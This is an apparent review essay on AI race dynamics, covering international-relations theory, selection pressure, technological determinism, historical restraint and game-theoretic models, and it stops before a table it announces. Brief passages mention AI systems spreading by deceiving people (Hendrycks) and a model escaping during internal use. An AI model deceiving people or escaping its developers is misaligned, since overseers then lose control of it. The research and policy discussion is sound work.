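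Even a commitment problem may have a solution. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A country with a lead in AI could similarly share access to its models or accept a limit on its computing power. If A in the example slowed its breakthrough enough to keep B's chance of winning near 70%, B would have no reason to rush into war.

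Fearon and Jervis disagree about the assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if they only needed to coordinate, because they could simply talk. Jervis thinks that voicing a suspicion can make the other side suspicious too, and that a government cannot bind its successors. Jervis seems closer to the truth about AI, since a promise to hold back would have to last for years and survive changes of leadership.

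With no authority above states, an AI race is likely if a small lead can quickly become military dominance, but much less likely if power shifts slowly and a state that falls behind can still defend itself.

### Selection favours whoever competes hardest

The argument from anarchy is about what leaders choose, but the argument from selection applies even if most of them choose restraint. Competitors who sacrifice other values for an advantage will grow and the rest will shrink, until hardly any competitors hold back.

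Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so their combined waste wipes out all their profits. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others notice and disconnect theirs too, until nobody earns anything. A farmer with a conscience could keep his filter running, but he would lose money and eventually have to sell his farm, perhaps to someone less scrupulous.

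In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers where competition could lead. People enjoy play, art, friendship and conversation, which may have helped our ancestors to survive. In a future economy of digital minds, those that did nothing but work might earn more money and make more copies of themselves than the others. The world could become richer and more technologically advanced while losing everything that made it worth living in. Bostrom thinks that reliably preventing this would take a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government.

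Dan Hendrycks applies the theory of evolution to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, later generations that resemble earlier ones, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different models and base new ones on those that did well, while customers adopt some and abandon others. Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to lead companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, and he fears that the systems that spread most will be those best at gaining influence, including by deception.

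People could lose power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes companies and governments replacing people with AI one job at a time, because any that refused would fall behind. Institutions that no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers might then stop serving them. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, calls this kind of outcome "competitive erosion" in an essay she wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 (Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*).

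Abundance might not ease competition for long, because digital minds could multiply quickly. Ten doublings of the population would use up a thousandfold increase in wealth and leave each mind as poor as before.

### What selection needs, and how cooperation evolves

Selection can remove restraint only if restraint makes a competitor less likely to survive. In the lake example, it does, but a fine of $300 a month would change that. A farmer who disconnected his filter would then earn $699 instead of $700, so he would leave it running. The farms would still compete, perhaps by looking for cheaper filters. Customers can have a similar effect if they avoid AI products they consider unsafe.

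Selection also takes time and works best on large populations. Three companies lead American AI development, and one could fail because of a lawsuit or a bad investment unrelated to how carefully it tested its models. Selection can therefore do little among a handful of companies over a few years, though an aggressive rival can still frighten careful companies into copying it. The argument becomes more persuasive if millions of AI systems compete with and copy one another for decades.

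Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation. The biologist Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) describes five ways this can happen. In each, a helper takes a loss *c* to give someone else a benefit *b*.

| Mechanism | Why helping can pay | Helping can spread if |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The other is a relative who shares a fraction *r* of the helper's genes | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* |
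| Direct reciprocity | The two will meet again with probability *w* | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others will know the helper's reputation with probability *q* | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers deal mostly with neighbouring helpers | *b*/*c* > number of neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers outgrow other groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + (group size ÷ number of groups) |

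Reciprocity seems the most relevant to AI developers. If two developers have a 90% chance of dealing with each other again, a precaution needs to benefit one only 1.11 times as much as it costs the other to be worth taking. If they expect one company to win outright soon, and the chance of meeting again is 20%, the benefit has to be five times the cost. The prospect of an outright winner would therefore undermine cooperation between rivals who might otherwise have good reason to help each other. Verification supports cooperation by making it easier to know who has kept a promise, which raises *q*.

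Ammann argues that coordination can itself be a winning strategy, so competition may favour the honesty and mutual respect that make coordination possible. Members of a coalition could trade and share the cost of defence, while outsiders would miss these benefits. Like Jervis's most stable world, her argument depends on defence having the advantage, because a coalition that must spend everything on defence has nothing left to make joining worthwhile. Her best guess is that defence does have the advantage, but she says it is hard to know.

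Reciprocity also offers little protection to anyone who cannot return a favour. It could keep AI developers, or even AI systems, cooperating with one another while people with nothing to offer them lost out. Reciprocity is therefore a weaker reply to the warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to the claim that competition destroys all cooperation.

### Technology follows its own course

Technological determinism is the view that technology largely develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a moderate version in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He accepts that people make real choices about technology in particular cases, but argues that economic and military competition narrows those choices over longer periods and across many societies. A society that turns down a powerful technology may lose its markets or its independence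 to one that adopts it. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by other countries.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that barriers can only delay it. They expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them, because a thousand copies of a robot that needs no human helper can do a thousand jobs at once.

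The main historical evidence for this view is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also note that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

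Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can permanently prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They think governments could easily hold back nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else could replace them and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They see human cloning as a weak counterexample because it would take decades to give a country any advantage.

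Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor will not stop an invention. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the inventors agreed to stop, or if a government stopped them, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium production. The claim about quick and overwhelming gains is more important, and testing it means looking for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue.

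### Technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists many technologies that have advanced far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own research and then ruled out certain experiments. Useful discoveries can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

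Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, looks at technologies with military or strategic value. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

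Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is, because they remember the weapons that states built better than those they didn't, and tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Elsewhere he mentions a list of about 160 possible cases, but says that many need much more investigation. Some may not count as restraint at all. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers' feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but petrol cars could also go further without stopping.

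The research group AI Impacts has studied three cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. In the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa summarises his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's findings.

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
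- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it. In the United States, safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier. Researchers did not run the first such trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this restraint cost at least 100,000 lives.

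Korzekwa thinks social norms were a large part of the explanation, especially when regulations backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission could have lost its standing with doctors and perhaps gone out of business. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, because people would blame them for approving something harmful but would hardly notice if they blocked something useful.

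These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever is valuable. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people build whatever promises quick and overwhelming gains. Korzekwa's biggest doubt is about who could have captured the value. Cooling the planet would benefit almost everyone, so no single country had an overwhelming reason to do it. An AI company, by contrast, can keep the money it makes from selling its product.

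Maas likewise expects AI to be harder to restrain than many earlier technologies. Some of those needed years of expensive work before they were useful, while AI developers can make money at every stage. Korzekwa adds that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Restraint might also have to be nearly perfect, since a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. Some governments abandoned their nuclear programmes, but others still built thousands of warheads.

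AI should in one respect be easier to resist than the technologies in the AI Impacts cases, because a developer that lost control of a powerful AI could die along with everyone else. The people who held back in those cases were mostly protecting others. Grace argues that if people understood that a technology was this dangerous to its makers, they would feel no economic pressure to build it. But many developers may not believe that AI is this dangerous.

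In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the claim by Barnett and colleagues may be impossible to test. If people fail to build something, a determinist can always say that its advantages weren't overwhelming or that someone will build it eventually. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations tend to share, but Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and did not use them for transport. His more useful example is renewable energy. Governments paid to develop solar and wind power long before they could compete with coal, which changed which technologies became cheap first.

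The order and timing of inventions matter a great deal for AI. Barnett and colleagues allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, even if they can't prevent it for good. Pacing is a form of delay, so someone could agree with their whole account of history and still think that rivals should spend two extra years on safety before building the next generation of models.

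### "Racing will happen" and "racing is right"

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would be in their interests. Chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Similarly, AI developers could be racing even though arriving first would not benefit them. She compares them to cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

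A prediction that racing will happen needs different premises depending on the argument behind it.

| Argument | What must be true for racing to be inevitable |
|---|---|
| Anarchy | A lead in AI quickly brings dominance, and rivals can neither verify a deal nor make promises that last |
| Selection | Restraint makes developers less likely to survive, no rule or agreement changes this, and selection has time to work |
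| Technology's own course | AI offers gains so quick and large that someone will always pursue them, and delaying them is impossible or makes no difference |

None of these premises implies that racing is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing serves each player's own interests but leaves both worse off than if neither had raced. To justify racing, someone must also show that its benefits outweigh the added risk of disaster, or that holding back would make things worse.

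Many people offer the second justification, which Grace describes in Time as the worry that if a careful developer pauses, a more reckless one will decide everyone's future. This would be a good reason to race if the careful developer could stay careful while racing, and if its speed did not push the reckless one to go faster. But if both would lose control of what they built, it would hardly matter which of them built it first.

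Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable. They want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help speed up the inevitable. Drago finds this inconsistent, since something inevitable needs no help. Barnett and colleagues could answer that speed still matters because people will die while waiting for cures. But if timing matters, it also matters whether developers have had enough time to make AI safe, and a delay can't be dismissed as pointless just because the technology will eventually arrive.

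## When does self-interest favour racing, and when restraint?

Even a purely selfish developer may want to slow down, because it could lose everything it hoped to gain in a disaster. Whether it slows down depends on how likely the disaster is, how much it would gain by being first, and what its rivals would do if it slowed. Several groups of researchers have modelled these factors formally and reached different conclusions, largely because they made different assumptions about what happens when one competitor holds back.

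### Choosing safety once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses once how much safety *s* to aim for, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

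A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

The danger also depends on what the teams know about one another. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2.

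| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger falls as enmity falls, and it usually rises with the number of teams. But when each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if *µ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the danger falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

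More surprisingly, knowing the teams' skill levels increases the danger. Suppose everyone knows that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The second team lets the leader win only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With an enmity *e* of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knew nothing about anyone's skill would have less reason to take such a risk, because cutting safety probably wouldn't change whether it won.

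### When falling behind makes a rival reckless

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy safely. In each period, a state decides whether to deploy and, if so, whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

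A close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little hope of winning, that state waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the trailing state still has a real chance, it will gamble on a technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. A policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind could therefore be riskier than one that lets it draw level.

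Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state deploys anything until they are level, and then they use the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts would help, because the states would already be taking as much risk as they could. When a model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so real states might do worse.

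### Racing and pacing over time

In both of these models, competitors cannot change how fast they develop in response to what a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can do this at every moment.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Development speed | Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. |
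| Safety threshold | The highest capability that is safe. It rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. |
| Hazard rate, *λ* | The chance of disaster per unit of time, if none has happened yet. It is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Beyond that it is positive, and it may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety. |
| Profits | A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. |
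| Discount rate, *r* | How much less the firms value later profits. |

A firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival with capability *A*₂ earns exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂) per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, so pausing does not remove the danger at once.

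Suppose that *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, so *α* − *β* is 0.2. Let *g* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.3, with time measured in years, and let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. These numbers are only illustrative. Both firms start exactly on the threshold.

- If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay on the threshold. Their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current annual profit.
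- If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year until disaster strikes. Each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *λ*) = 1/(0.1 + *λ*) times its current annual profit.

With no danger, racing would be worth 10, twice as much as pacing. At a hazard of 0.1, which is about a 10% chance of disaster each year, racing and pacing are each worth 5. Above that hazard, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

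Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that a shared preference is not necessarily an equilibrium. Whether they will pace depends on whether either could gain by speeding up alone.

### Three regions

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. They find three regions.

| Hazard | Hazard in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
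|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, *λ* is replaced by an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

In the lowest region, either firm can profit by breaking a pacing arrangement. A firm that races from a tie gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, because the rival cannot go faster. If that value is higher than the value of pacing, a promise to pace cannot last.

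The upper cut-off is higher because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together. Suppose a firm is ahead, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader drops to speed *g*, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.25 a year in the example, and it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If both firms slow down, each loses only 0.1, because the other's slower progress does less harm to its profits. When the hazard is between these two figures, a firm will pace if its rival paces and race if its rival races, so the middle region resembles the assurance game.

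In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it. Once they are level, both advance with the safety threshold. The leader gives up its lead because it expects its rival to stop racing once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms could also pace under a "grim trigger", in which both pace until one breaks away and then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer it to racing.

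Even in the top region, whether firms pace depends on where they start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long wait with no growth and continuing danger. In the example, if the hazard is 0.2, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.6 years, and would otherwise race. Firms may therefore find it easier to slow down early than after several years of racing.

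### Faster safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs in the example would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. At a hazard of 0.15, where either outcome had been possible, only pacing would remain. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero as firms get further above the threshold, and is low enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

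This is compatible with Stafford and colleagues' finding that safety improvements could increase the danger, because the two results concern different kinds of improvement. Raising the threshold lets firms advance further without risk, whereas lowering the hazard makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold. Lowering the hazard favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. Better methods for proving that a model is safe might raise the threshold, while better emergency shutdown procedures might lower the hazard.

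The model cannot show whether firms would pay for faster safety progress, because *g* is fixed and nobody in the model chooses it.

Patience does not affect the cut-offs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, patience favours pacing, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race. In Fearon's model of war, by contrast, patience made a declining state more likely to attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind loses profits, but its rival cannot conquer it. Their model therefore fits companies better than hostile states, although they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

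### Hidden capabilities

Companies often have better models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a delay of *L*. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival may respond by racing, but it cannot close the gap.

The firms can sustain pacing despite longer delays when the hazard is higher. In the example, the longest delay they can tolerate is about eight months at a hazard of 0.12, 1.8 years at 0.15 and 4.6 years at 0.2. Above 0.25, they can sustain pacing at any delay, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody could detect it. Secrecy therefore does most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But openness does not guarantee pacing, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at any delay. If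 two firms are level and one will race regardless, the other cannot make anyone safer by slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outsiders, such as the AI evaluation organisation METR, track their internal progress. They assume that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If a model can escape or cause harm while a company is using it internally, that assumption is too optimistic and there is another reason for outside monitoring.

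### Why information hurts in one model and helps in the other

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. In the first model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. They cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one, so they can use the information only to work out how much risk they need to take to win. In the second model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so a firm that expects its rival to notice has less to gain by speeding up.

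This suggests that inspectors should report whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing exactly how close its rivals are to overtaking it. This may be hard in practice, because a company that knows how fast a rival is moving can often estimate the rival's capabilities.

Information about a rival's progress could also become dangerous late in a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to AGI. But if a trailing state learns that its rival is about to deploy AGI, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

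### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In the models discussed so far, more danger eventually makes competitors more careful, but Tan argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference once a race is under way.

Suppose that AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy, that it is safe with probability *π*, and that a failure costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

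- for deploying first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- for letting the rival deploy first, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a developer deploys first or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is one half and *D* is 1,000, deploying first is worth −460 and coming second is worth −500. If *D* rises to 10,000, the figures are −4,960 and −5,000, so deploying first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". With a *D* of 1,000, it runs from a *V* of 20 to a *V* of 1,020, and it widens as *D* grows.

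The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one side does not deploy, the other will, with the same chance of disaster. This leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, worth 0 to both. The assumption may be fair for the last weeks of a race, when the two sides can no longer stop each other, but it is less convincing for the years before that, when competitors have time to see each other slow down and respond. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war does make attacking first less attractive.

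Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a developer believes that its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, deploying first is worth an extra 100 when *D* is 1,000. This extra value, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", rises with *D*, so the developers who most fear a disaster may be in the greatest hurry to build AGI.

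Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the suicide region completely. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the sides could agree in advance to share the benefits. In the example above, the side that comes second would need about 49.5% of them. This supports Drexler's view that a fair division reduces the pressure to race, but Drexler hoped that very unequal divisions might be enough, whereas Tan's has to be almost equal.

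Tan also expects smaller AI disasters to have little effect, because they would not make winning less valuable. But they could make developers think AGI is less likely to be safe. In Tan's formula, halving this probability, *π*, from 50% to 25% doubles the value AGI must have before anyone rushes to deploy it, from 20 to 40.

The size of the disaster matters a great deal in the model by Roussel and colleagues because pausing is an option. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which is 1. The formulas give three ranges of *C* when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and a small advantage usually decides who wins.

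| Cost of losing control | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

The pattern is the same as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the states are less sure who would win, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to change the result. If the lead is so large that the leader would win 95% of the time when both states made the same choice, the leader would pause at any positive value of *C*, but the laggard would race unless *C* was above about 3.9.

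### More competitors

Two-player models leave out the effect of having many competing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

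Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Firms would suffer from a disaster whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan makes a similar argument, but Dziuda's applies only when there are enough competitors. Her argument may also explain why the heads of some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a common rule would free them from a contest they would rather not be in.

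Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore do harm in an industry with few competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule might make. In its scenario, three companies develop AI during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable.

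| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the rewards for arriving early until racing companies chose to spend 50%, so these figures are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The rule in the last row would nearly halt capability research, and a delay of only a year would leave most of the danger in place.

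Companies race in Gan's model for two main reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, since the other two bear the rest. Each can also improve its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving sooner, although the companies as a group gain nothing from this. The prize explains about two-thirds of the extra risk from racing in the 75% case and a little under half in the 25% case. These figures are averages because each reason strengthens the other, so the prize's share depends on which one Gan removes first.

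The chance of catastrophe is 75% with three companies, 53% with two, and 81% with four or five. Better safety research lowers the danger, but the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit. One company acting alone achieves fairly little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

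If all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan notes that real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

### What one competitor can achieve alone

The models make different assumptions about what happens if one competitor holds back and the others do not agree to join it.

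| Model | Effect of holding back alone |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own AI is safer if it wins, but a less careful team is more likely to win |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader can keep everyone safe until its rival catches up, but a firm level with a racing rival achieves nothing |
| Tan | None, because the rival deploys with the same risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down too, if they find the commitment credible |
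| Gan | It removes most of its own share of the danger, and rivals slow down partway |

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about a leader that slows first, because firms in their model can change speed at any time. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. Real companies can change their plans, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's view. But there are more than two real companies, so the leader would have to expect every close pursuer to stop after catching up.

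### Who suffers, and who judges the risk

In all these models, self-interest can lead to restraint only because a disaster is assumed to strike everyone in the race. But a disaster could kill many people and still leave AI companies in business. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so they would ignore such a disaster. Suppose the hazard to the public is 0.3 a year, but only one disaster in four would end the firms' profits. The hazard to the firms is then 0.075, which in the earlier example is low enough to make racing the only equilibrium. If the hazard to the firms themselves were 0.3, they would pace. Laws that made companies pay for harm to others would bring the two figures closer together.

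The models also assume that competitors judge the risk correctly, or at least agree about it. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much risk the people who control AI development think they are taking.

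Suppose the true hazard is 0.3, but one of Fudenberg and Koh's two firms thinks it is 0.05. That firm values racing at 6.7 and pacing at 5, so it races whatever its rival does. At the true hazard, racing is worth only 2.5. The other firm may know this, but if the two are level, it can do no better than race too, so one firm's underestimate can lead both to race. More competitors make such a mistake more likely. If each developer independently had a one-in-five chance of underestimating the hazard this badly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 36% with two developers and 67% with five.

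## How do people and AI models behave in experimental AI races?

Formal models show what competitors should do if they follow their interests. To find out what they actually do, researchers have paid people to compete in a simplified AI race and tested language models in the same race.

### A race between two strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed for "technological supremacy" with one other company, run by an anonymous participant.

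In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

- If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit.
- If both chose Unsafe, each got 2.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. The company that had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. If the companies were level, they split the prize.

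Only the winner of the race could suffer a setback, losing everything earned in it, including the payments for each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, which varied between groups of participants.

Here is an invented race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A's progress | B's progress |
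|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6.0 |

A wins by half a step and earns 108.4 units, or about £2.17, including the prize. But A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so A has a 36% chance (three-fifths of 60%) of losing it all. B keeps 6.6 units, or about 13p, whatever happens to A.

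The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

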